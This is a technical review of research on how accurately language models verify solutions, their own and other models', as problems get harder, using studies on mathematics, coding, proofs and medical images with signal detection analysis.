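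The researchers found the same pattern when they measured difficulty without average pass rates, which require an answer key. They instead sampled eight answers to each problem from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and counted a problem as harder the more those answers disagreed. The fall in the acceptance of correct answers also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter verifier and with two quite different prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem before judging.

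### Why correct answers suffer first

Verifiers in this study, like the models that Sun and colleagues tested, often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were checking. A verifier that can't solve the problem rejects a correct answer because it differs from its own wrong one.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of which share a colour, and returning either of those two makes the bags match. The probability is therefore 2/6, or 1/3. The average pass rate on this problem was only 7.5%, but Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, answered it correctly. GPT-4o, acting as verifier, correctly identified six balls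 that Bob could return, two of which would make the bags match. It then counted only one specific ball as favourable, calculated 1/5, and marked the correct answer wrong.

To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's verdicts and look for mistakes in the solutions GPT-4o had worked out itself. When GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its verdict contained such a mistake 39.1% of the time. This leaves most of the false rejections unexplained, assuming that GPT-4.1-mini spotted the mistakes reliably. It may not have been able to solve the problems either.

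A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares results will accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong result. A mathematics problem with an open-ended answer has many possible wrong results, so a verifier that cannot solve the problem will tend to reject every answer, including correct ones. Its false acceptance rate could therefore stay level or even fall as problems get harder, even as it loses the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

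Solvers and verifiers are more likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance on multiple-choice questions, which explains why the verifiers did worse than random guessing on hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning. Their balanced accuracy, which counts correct and wrong answers equally, fell below 50%. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. When the solver is also wrong, their choices match half the time if both pick at random between the two wrong options, so the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers.

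| Options | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| Open-ended | 0% | near 0% | near 50% |

Zhou and colleagues give the calculation for three options, and the same method gives the other rows. Their appendix attributes the correct rejections to cases where solver and verifier pick the same wrong option, but a verifier of this kind rejects when they pick different options. Scores fell below chance in ordinary-language reasoning, which includes a benchmark with the three options "yes", "no" and "uncertain", but not in the ten-option knowledge questions or in mathematics.

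The false acceptance rate on problems a verifier cannot solve depends heavily on the answer format. If a study used three-option questions for the hard problems and open-ended ones for the easy problems, false acceptance could appear to rise with difficulty solely because of the change in format.

### Better solvers, but not better checkers

Zhou and colleagues found that models with higher pass rates were better verifiers overall, but that this relationship mostly disappeared on hard problems. They split the problems into ten bands by the average pass rate of 15 models. On problems of medium difficulty, with average pass rates of 40 to 50%, the correlation between solving and verifying ability was above 0.9. On hard problems, with average pass rates of 10 to 30%, balanced accuracy levelled off near 0.65 in mathematics and hardly changed with the verifier's ability in the other two subject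 areas.

In the band from 20 to 30%, for example, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers was nearly identical, at around 0.7. The researchers explain this by saying that even the best of these models could not solve such problems reliably, and that a verifier has to reach a certain level before its verdicts improve. This doesn't fully explain why the two models verified equally well. If both checked answers by solving the problems, Qwen3-32B should have recognised more of the correct answers, because it solved about 50% more problems.

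The bigger verifier may have accepted more correct answers and also more wrong ones. Balanced accuracy cannot distinguish these changes. A score of 0.65 could come from a verifier that accepts 50% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, or from one that accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. A plateau in balanced accuracy shows that the verdicts are not becoming more informative overall, but it doesn't show which kind of error the bigger verifier makes.

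Being able to solve a problem did not ensure that a model checked answers to it accurately. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had pass rates close to 100%, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem can still miss a flaw in another solution, or accept a wrong answer because the argument for it is persuasive.

### Who wrote the wrong answers?

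The researchers found no trend in false acceptance as problems got harder, but the way they collected the answers weakens this finding. The verdicts in each difficulty group cover wrong answers from 15 solvers, and the mix of solvers changes with difficulty.

A verifier's false acceptance rate can rise on harder problems simply because a larger share of the wrong answers comes from stronger solvers, whose errors tend to be harder to spot. Suppose that a verifier accepts 30% of a weak solver's wrong answers and 80% of a strong solver's, however hard the problem is. On an easy problem, the strong solver may get all 64 attempts right while the weak solver supplies four wrong answers, so the overall rate is 30%. On a hard problem, the strong solver supplies four wrong answers and the weak solver, if it never succeeds, supplies eight, which raises the overall rate to 47%.

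The changing mix should therefore raise the measured rate as problems get harder. Zhou and colleagues saw no consistent rise, so the false acceptance rate for any one solver's answers may fall with difficulty. This would happen if verifiers rejected every answer to problems they cannot solve.

Holding the solver fixed would settle this. In a separate analysis of how much verification helps, the researchers paired two verifiers, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, with a weak, a medium and a strong solver, and measured difficulty by each solver's success. In every pairing, the verifier accepted more correct answers as problems got easier. They report that both verifiers rejected fewer errors from stronger solvers, but they describe no trend in how often the verifiers rejected wrong answers as difficulty changed. This is only weak support for the pooled result, because the analysis was meant to compare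 the benefits of the two verifiers, not to test for such a trend.

In the same analysis, filtering by either verifier raised accuracy on the hardest problems by at most 10 points, and GPT-4o did little better than the much smaller Qwen model. Some of this is inevitable when a solver's pass rate is low, because there are few correct answers for any verifier to find.

Across the whole study, only about one in 15 of the answers each verifier judged were its own, so the results are mainly about models checking one another. Results for self-verification could differ a good deal from the average without noticeably changing it.

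### Verifiers that reason at length

The 15 models gave fairly short justifications for their verdicts. Zhou and colleagues also tested two verifiers that produce long chains of reasoning first, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Like the others, they accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, but they alone also accepted more of the wrong ones. The trend appeared in both models and all three subject areas.

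The results for these two verifiers are the best direct evidence that false acceptance rises with difficulty. They may be more relevant to current systems than the results for the other 15, since most leading models now reason at length. The changing mix of solvers would also push these two verifiers' rates up, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ordinary models judged answers from the same solvers and showed no such trend.

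The researchers describe the rise with difficulty as an advantage of long reasoning on easy problems. It does not mean that long reasoning makes a verifier worse on hard ones. An ordinary model that skims an answer will miss errors at every level of difficulty, and its false acceptance rate will look flat. A model that works through the answer carefully can catch nearly all the errors in easy problems but fewer in hard ones. Its rate rises from a lower starting point, and it might still accept fewer wrong answers than the ordinary model at every level of difficulty.

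The scoring could also contribute to the trend. If a verifier ran out of space before giving a verdict, the researchers counted this as half an acceptance. This presumably happened most often on hard problems, where the reasoning is long. If a verifier normally accepts fewer than half of the wrong answers, each unfinished verdict would raise its measured false acceptance rate. Two models from the same family are also too few to establish the trend as a general property of reasoning models.

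### A model's own programs

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how a model judges its own programs and programs written by people at different levels of difficulty. They used 200 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming competition whose beginner contests label problems from A to F in rough order of difficulty. They gave DeepSeek-V3, an open model, a problem and a program, and asked whether the program was correct.

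The model's accuracy fell steadily as the problems got harder when people had written the programs, but it recovered on the hardest problems when the model had written them itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise its own mistakes even on tasks where it usually fails. They compare this to people, who are confident that they will solve very easy problems and fail very hard ones, and are least certain in between. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, showed a similar but smaller recovery.

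The study reports plain accuracy, which can recover even when the verifier is getting worse. On the hardest problems, almost all of the model's programs are wrong, so accuracy there mostly measures how often the verifier rejects wrong programs. If a verifier judges wrong programs more accurately than correct ones, a larger share of wrong programs will raise its accuracy.

The table shows a hypothetical verifier that gets worse in both respects at each higher level of difficulty. It judges its own programs, fewer of which are correct as difficulty rises, and a set of human-written programs, half of which are correct at every level.

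| Problems | Model's pass rate | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy on its own programs | Accuracy on human programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 15% | 94.5% | 90% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Hard | 5% | 40% | 25% | 73% | 57.5% |

From medium to hard problems, the verifier accepts fewer correct programs and more wrong ones, but its accuracy on its own programs rises from 70% to 73%. Its accuracy on human programs keeps falling as problems get harder. These are the two curves Zhang and colleagues found, and a verifier with no special insight into its own mistakes can produce both.

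The researchers' interpretation may still be partly right. A model might process programs in its own style more easily than programs written by people, which the researchers suggest often use logic unlike anything in the model's training data. The smaller recovery in QwQ-32B is consistent with both explanations. It could reflect the way the model reasons, as they suggest, but it would also occur if QwQ-32B solved more of the hardest problems and so had fewer failures to reject. Separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs would distinguish these possibilities.

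*Checking the Checkers* reports that general-purpose language models lose about 20 points of accuracy when they judge hard items, while the best verification systems lose about 8. These drops could come from accepting more wrong answers or from rejecting more correct ones.

### Judges that got the question wrong themselves

Average difficulty is a rough guide to which problems a particular verifier can solve. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly by checking whether each judge had answered the question correctly itself.

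The researchers used 200 questions: 40 on mathematics and reasoning from the MT-Bench benchmark, and 160 new ones on business and finance, written with the help of experts. Six models answered all of them, giving 1,200 answers. Three human analysts graded each answer against a reference solution and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers discarded the 13% of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges, each giving the majority verdict of five attempts. In one task they graded answers one at a time, and in the other they picked the better of two answers, exactly one of which was correct.

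The researchers scored the judges by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the human graders after allowing for chance:

kappa = 1 − (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows the results when the judges had no reference solution.

| Judge | Single answers, judge was right | Single answers, judge was wrong | Pairs, judge was right | Pairs, judge was wrong |
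|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The three strongest judges agreed with the human graders much less on questions the judges themselves had got wrong. For the two weakest, the results vary between tasks, perhaps because their agreement was poor to begin with. GPT-4o's kappa over all single answers was 0.48, higher than its kappa on either the questions it got right or the ones it got wrong. The combined kappa can be higher because it also reflects how well a judge tells easy questions from hard ones.

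Kappa also falls when correct answers become rarer, even if the judge doesn't change. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.48 if 70% of the answers are correct, and 0.36 if only 20% are. Other models probably also did badly on the questions that a judge got wrong, so part of the drop for single answers may come from having fewer correct answers to judge. The pairs avoid this problem because each contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the drop for the strong judges is nearly as clear on pairs.

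Both tasks have a subtler flaw, which is that the judges graded their own answers along with those of other models. A judge that favours its own answers would do better on questions it had answered correctly, where accepting its own answer is right, and worse on questions it had answered wrongly, where accepting it is a mistake. This would happen even if the judge understood both groups of questions equally well. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, the judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. This bias must account for some of the drop, although most of the answers came from other models.

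In another part of the experiment, the researchers edited the human-written reference solutions to contain an error and a wrong final answer. Judges given these references rejected a great many correct answers but accepted few wrong ones. Irrelevant references, taken from other questions, did not have this effect. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when a verifier made a mistake in its own solution, but here the researchers planted the mistake, which makes it much clearer that the wrong solution caused the rejections.

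The outcome was different when the reference was the judge's own answer. In the paired task, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on those it had answered wrongly, worse than the 0.28 it achieved with no reference. A correct reference written by a person raised kappa to 0.80 on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong. The judge could evidently compare an answer with a solution, but on those questions it had lacked a correct solution to use.

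The "judge was wrong" group is based on one answer per question, so it includes many questions that the judge could have answered correctly on another attempt. If verdicts keep getting worse as the pass rate approaches zero, the drop for problems that the judge can never solve would be larger than the table shows.

### When the model made the mistake itself

A verifier that solves the problem and compares answers behaves differently when it judges its own work, because it is likely to repeat its own mistakes. The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the model's pass rate on a problem, and let c be the chance that two of its wrong answers to that problem are the same. If the model checks an answer by solving the problem afresh, independently of the first attempt, then

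share of correct answers accepted = p

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − p) × c.

The second line holds because the model accepts a wrong answer only if its new attempt is also wrong (probability 1 − p) and gives the same wrong result (probability c).

As problems get harder, p falls and 1 − p rises, which pushes the false acceptance rate up. But c may fall at the same time, because a model that misreads a problem the same way each time repeats one wrong answer, while a model that has no idea how to proceed may give a different one on every attempt. A model that solves a problem half the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake will accept 50% of its wrong answers to that problem. On a problem it can never solve, it will accept all of its wrong answers if it always makes the same mistake, but only 10% if it spreads its attempts evenly over ten wrong answers.

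Studies suggest that models' errors are sometimes similar and sometimes varied. Zhang and colleagues recorded which test cases each wrong program failed. Programs written by models failed very similar sets of tests, especially when the same model had written them, while human programmers made a wider variety of errors. But the models' errors became more varied as problems got harder. Wrong answers to hard problems tend to differ from one another, which is also why disagreement between Qwen2.5-3B's answers worked as a measure of difficulty. A verifier that only re-solved each problem would therefore have its highest false acceptance rate on problems where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and these need not be the hardest ones.

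*Verification Mirage* tested self-verification in six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. When they saw the wrong answer and were asked whether it was correct, they accepted it 71.0% of the time on average. The two rates are close, as they would be if the models checked an answer mostly by looking at the image and answering the question again. The similarity doesn't prove this, since a model could also accept an answer because it agrees with whatever it reads.

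The researchers also compared medical and general questions about images. Five models accepted wrong answers to the medical questions more often, by 22 to 34 percentage points. This gap may not be due to difficulty, because the two sets of questions differ in subject, in the visual detail they require and in how much similar material was in the models' training data. The researchers did not sort the questions by how often each model can answer them.

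*Mining or Synthesis?* sorts mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needs before a solution passes the check, but its result concerns precision. The verifier's false acceptance rate is fixed in the paper's derivation, so precision falls only because the pass rate falls.

None of these studies compares how often a model accepts its own wrong answers on problems it never solves and on problems it sometimes solves. Zhou and colleagues already collected the necessary data, including 64 attempts by each model at each problem and each model's verdicts on a sample of its own answers. For each model, a researcher could compare how often it accepted its own wrong answers on problems it failed in all 64 attempts and on problems it solved in about half of them. Separating open-ended from multiple-choice questions would show how much of any difference comes from coincidence, and measuring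 how often the wrong answers repeat would show whether the formula above describes how models check.

Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that verdicts become less informative on harder problems. The best-established reason is that verifiers reject correct answers they cannot reproduce. The only direct evidence that false acceptance rises with difficulty comes from two reasoning models, which were mostly judging other models' answers. The high acceptance rates on medical images show that false acceptance can be a serious problem when models judge their own answers, but not that it gets worse with difficulty.

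## What makes a wrong answer hard for a model to reject?

A wrong answer is hard to reject when the verifier makes the same mistake as the solver, or when the solution reads so smoothly that the verifier misses the mistake. Many verifiers accept any answer they cannot fault, so a verifier that struggles to find errors accepts most wrong answers. How hard a wrong answer is to reject also depends on the difficulty of the problem, the strength of the solver, and the kind of answer the problem requires.

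### Solving the problem again

A verifier that solves the problem again and compares answers can get the right answer, the same wrong answer as the solver, or a different wrong answer. In the divisor example, where the solver answered 6 instead of 24, a verifier that overlooks one divisor gets 23. It still rejects the 6, but only because 6 doesn't match its own wrong answer.

| Verifier's own answer | Solver is right | Solver is wrong |
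|---|---|---|
| Right | accepts | rejects |
| Wrong, different from the solver's | rejects | rejects |
| Wrong, same as the solver's | impossible | accepts |

Only the case in the bottom row leads to a false acceptance. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems. These cases belong to the middle row. They used GPT-4.1-mini to look for the mistakes, and it had the correct answers to compare with, so it did not need to solve the problems itself. But the analysis covered only GPT-4o's checks of correct answers, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o accepted a wrong answer because it had made the same mistake.

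One of the researchers' examples shows how easily the middle row could turn into the bottom one. The problem states that some mammals have teeth, that humans have teeth, and that platypuses are mammals without teeth, and asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key gives "uncertain", because the premises don't rule out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B answered "uncertain". Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, judged Llama's reasoning mostly correct but rejected its answer, giving "no" as the correct one. If the solver had also answered "no", the verifier would presumably have accepted a wrong answer, and such coincidences are common when there are only three options.

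### Mistakes that do not show

Verifiers often accept wrong answers from strong solvers, which is hard to explain if they check answers by solving the problem again independently. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers on the problems that all 15 of their models had answered wrongly at least once in 64 attempts, using one wrong answer from each solver per problem. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. If it had checked by re-solving, it would have had to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B 83% of the time, even though most of the problems have open-ended answers.

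In all three subject areas, nearly all the verifiers rejected fewer errors from stronger solvers. The two verifiers that reason at length did too. Every solver faced the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty cannot explain the trend.

The researchers' explanation is that weak solvers make errors that are visible on the surface. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and solutions that stopped without giving an answer. The stronger the solver, the fewer of its wrong answers had any of these flaws.

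They illustrate this with a problem in which Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random. The task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (1 of the 36 possible cases) or both pick an odd prime (25 cases), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

- Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated which cases give an even sum, but then added the probabilities of all the cases, including those with an odd sum, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer.
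- GPT-4o forgot that both players could pick 2, and answered 25/36. Every later step followed from that omission without a contradiction. Qwen2.5-72B called the solution logically sound and accepted it.

The verifier solved this problem when it judged the first answer. When it judged the second, it adopted GPT-4o's false claim that the sum can be even only if both numbers are odd. A verifier can therefore repeat the solver's mistake by following the solution, even if it isn't prone to that mistake itself. The formula in the previous section assumes that the verifier solves the problem independently, so it would underestimate false acceptance in such cases.

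The researchers told the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, to solve the problem first, but it still rejected fewer errors from stronger solvers than from weaker ones. The prompt included the solver's answer, though, so the verifier's own attempt was not independent of it.

The drop from 68% to 17% may also be large partly because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family of models and tend to make some of the same mistakes, whereas Llama-3.1-8B comes from another developer. Shared mistakes within a family can't explain the whole trend, which also appears with verifiers from other families.

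Grading errors could also exaggerate the effect. If grading marks 2% of correct answers as wrong, a solver that is right 95% of the time will have 1.9 correct answers per hundred marked wrong, alongside 5 real errors, so more than a quarter of its "wrong" answers are right. For a solver that is right 30% of the time, the share is below 1%. A verifier that correctly accepted these answers would therefore appear to be fooled more often by the strong solver. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent errors with several other grading tools and two language models, which should have removed most such cases.

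The evidence that surface errors make wrong answers easier to reject is also indirect. Stronger solvers make fewer surface errors, and verifiers accept more of their wrong answers, but other things change with solver strength. A better test would compare wrong answers from the same solver with and without surface errors.

Whatever the cause, the effect is large enough to change which solver is worth using. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was only 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. A stronger verifier doesn't always solve the problem. In ordinary-language reasoning, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both accepted more than half of the wrong answers from the strongest solver tested, and GPT-4o accepted more of them.

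A model that checks its own work cannot choose whose answers it checks. As it improves, it contradicts itself less often, which removes some of the clues for finding its remaining errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checks worked less consistently on another benchmark than on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that a model may detect when its reasoning is fragile but still fail to detect that a fluent answer is false.

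### Leaning towards "yes"

A verifier can be fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still accept most of the wrong ones, if it rejects only answers that seem clearly bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, measures the ability to tell answers apart separately from the tendency to accept them. It assumes that the verifier gives each answer an internal score for how right it seems, and accepts any answer that scores above some threshold. Correct answers score higher on average, but some wrong answers score higher than some correct ones.

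Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A c of zero means that the verifier favours neither verdict, and a negative c means that it leans towards accepting. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, both measures follow from the correct acceptance rate t and the false acceptance rate f:

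d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(t) + z(f))

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(97.7%) is about 2. A verifier that accepts 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. One that accepts 97.7% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones also has a d′ of 2, but its c is −1. The second verifier distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones equally well, but it accepts about three times as many wrong ones.

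Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured both for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning, and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34.

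To test whether Gemma treated its own errors differently, the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. Some were plausible, some were on topic but clearly wrong, and some were unrelated. The prompt now called each answer "the candidate's answer", so it did not identify which ones were Gemma's.

Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of the plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It was worse at telling its own wrong answers from correct ones (sensitivity of 1.78, compared with 2.57 for the plausible answers), and it was also more biased towards saying "yes" to them (criterion of −1.14, compared with −0.78). It accepted 11% of the clearly wrong answers and 2% of the unrelated ones.

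The paper describes the stronger lean both as a bias towards self-generated answers and as a sign that these answers are harder to evaluate. The values of d′ and c cannot show which reading is right. Gemma accepted at least 97% of correct answers in every condition, so t hardly changed. If t is fixed, any rise in f lowers both d′ and c, and lowers c by half as much. The lower sensitivity and the stronger lean therefore both reflect the fact that Gemma accepted 59% of its own errors and 31% of GPT-4o's.

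The comparison also mixes authorship with difficulty. Gemma's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to every question, including the roughly three quarters that Gemma had presumably answered correctly. On those questions, Gemma had a right answer to compare with. If Gemma accepted 59% of GPT-4o's plausible answers to questions Gemma had failed, the same rate as for its own errors, and 22% of those to questions it had got right, the overall rate would be 31%, as observed, even though authorship made no difference. Comparing both kinds of wrong answer only on the questions Gemma had failed would separate the two effects.

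Other studies have found that verifiers are more lenient towards errors that resemble their own, but they don't fully separate the effects either. Lu and colleagues found that the more a solver's answers tended to resemble the verifier's, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across model families. In *Verification Mirage*, six models judged every wrong answer that any of them had given to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, after adjustments for the verifier's general leniency, differences between solvers and the dataset. The adjustments didn't cover whether the verifier could answer the question itself. A verifier judging its own error had always failed the question, but it may have known the answer to some of the questions that other models got wrong. Its extra leniency towards its own errors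 could come from shared blind spots, a familiar style or not knowing the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also examined when Gemma forms its verdict. They recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it reads, at the line break just after the answer, before Gemma had read the request to verify. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted which of its wrong answers Gemma would later accept, with an AUROC of 0.958. The probability Gemma had assigned to the answer when writing it was almost useless for this prediction, with an AUROC close to 0.5.

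An experiment on 1,000 of the questions suggests that Gemma uses this information. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of the answer with an uninformative average, sensitivity fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at only the line break, in one of the middle layers, raised it to 0.89. So on short factual questions, Gemma's verdict seems to come largely from how well the answer fits the question, not from a new attempt to answer it after the request to check.

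A model can recognize that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Gemma often did so, and when it replaced a wrong answer with another, the new one was correct only about a third of the time.

The researchers argue that this signal reflects more than the question's difficulty. They trained a second classifier to predict how reliably Gemma could answer each question over 20 attempts, and found that the two classifiers used almost perpendicular directions in the activations. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because classifiers with perpendicular directions can still make correlated predictions.

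Gemma leaned slightly towards rejecting its answers, rather than accepting them, in part of a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When "neither" was right, Gemma accepted 55% of its correct answers and 34% of its wrong ones, for a c of 0.15. It was much worse at telling right from wrong here than on trivia, with a sensitivity of only 0.53, yet it accepted a smaller share of its wrong answers.

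### Proofs with no answer to compare

A proof often has no final answer for the verifier to compare with its own. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads, most of them open-ended. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote solutions in separate steps. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked a necessary justification or relied on an earlier wrong step.

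The table shows how the three models and two weaker ones judged the steps, whichever model had written them. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas above.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 2.38 | −0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 21.4% | 1.97 | −0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 1.80 | −1.06 |
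| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1.03 | −1.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 0.88 | −1.71 |

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than twice as many wrong steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because its threshold for accepting a step was more lenient. Its sensitivity was only slightly lower. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B were both less sensitive and more lenient, and accepted nearly everything.

The weak verifiers here accepted wrong proofs, whereas those that Zhou and colleagues tested on hard problems rejected correct answers they could not reproduce. This is probably because a verifier checking a proof has no short answer to compare with its own. It can only read the argument, and if it can't follow the mathematics, it finds no flaw and accepts. Being unable to solve a problem may therefore lead a verifier to reject correct short answers but accept wrong proofs.

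Missing justifications are especially easy to overlook. Pandit and colleagues examined the verdicts of one verifier, Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a proof by cases from Claude Sonnet 4 that left out a case. As with GPT-4o's answer about the primes, neither solution contained an inconsistency, so the verifier had to notice what was missing.

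The researchers also compared how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own steps and each other's. GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to accept correct steps when they had written them. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of those written by GPT-5. GPT-5's acceptance rates varied less. Claude accepted nearly all correct steps, whichever of the three models had written them.

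Whether a verifier rejected a wrong step depended more on which model had written the step than on whether the verifier had written it itself. Gemini and GPT-5 both rejected Gemini's wrong steps least often, and all three verifiers, including Claude, found Claude's the easiest to catch. If models mainly missed their own errors, each would have done worst on its own steps, but only Gemini did. The pattern fits better with the finding that errors from weaker solvers are easier to spot.

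The experts' marking of steps may exaggerate how easy Claude's errors were to catch. They also marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, so a verifier that found one early error could correctly reject every step that followed from it. Claude's solutions had the most steps and the smallest share of correct ones, so finding one error could produce many correct rejections. Scoring whole solutions avoids this repeated counting. When the researchers treated a solution as accepted only if the verifier had accepted every step, GPT-5 accepted 6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 9% and Claude 41%. These rates again cover solutions from all three models, and a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the step it rejected was correct.

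On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving. But on a solution with few correct steps, even a verifier that guessed at random would score higher than the solver.

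## Does the difference between solving and checking shrink or grow with more capable models?

Larger models are better than smaller ones at checking a fixed set of answers. It is less clear whether they also gain more from checking their own answers, because their mistakes become harder to spot as they improve. Song and colleagues found that one measure of the gain rises with model size, but Lu and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested gained almost nothing. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that the stronger of two models left more of its correct answers unused. Each study measures something different, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

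### A gain that grows with size

Song and colleagues tested 21 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of 1,320 questions and then judged every answer once. The researchers chose base models because developers may already have trained assistants to improve on their own answers. They measured capability by pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training.

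When the models graded answers from 1 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 8, the relative gap rose with compute in every model family, except for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5. Song and colleagues suggest that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. They saw no such trend in the absolute gap, which is the number of points that checking adds.

The result also depends on how the model checks. When the models gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, and the researchers kept only the fifth of answers with the highest probability of "Correct", accuracy fell by 5.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 but rose by 7.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

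Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve by checking themselves, but their figures are less clear-cut. Qwen-2 0.5B, one of their examples, improved with seven of the eight variants of the check, by up to 4.6 points, but its gain was always below one point with written checks.

### How much of the growth is arithmetic?

As the worked example in the first section showed, the relative gap rises with the pass rate p even if checking never improves. For any fixed acceptance rates t (correct answers) and f (wrong answers),

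relative gap = (t/f − 1)·p / (1 + (t/f − 1)·p).

If t is only slightly larger than f, the relative gap is close to (t/f − 1) × p, so it rises almost in proportion to accuracy. The two therefore look much alike when plotted against compute.

Given a model's accuracy and relative gap, the formula can also be solved for the ratio t/f that would produce that gap. The table gives this ratio for two of the families, using Song and colleagues' GSM8K results for grades of 8 or more. The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard for a given model, which matters little when t/f is close to 1.

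| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Implied t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 0.97 | 1.8% | 1.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.44 | 12.2% | 1.29 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.64 | 1.6% | 1.06 |
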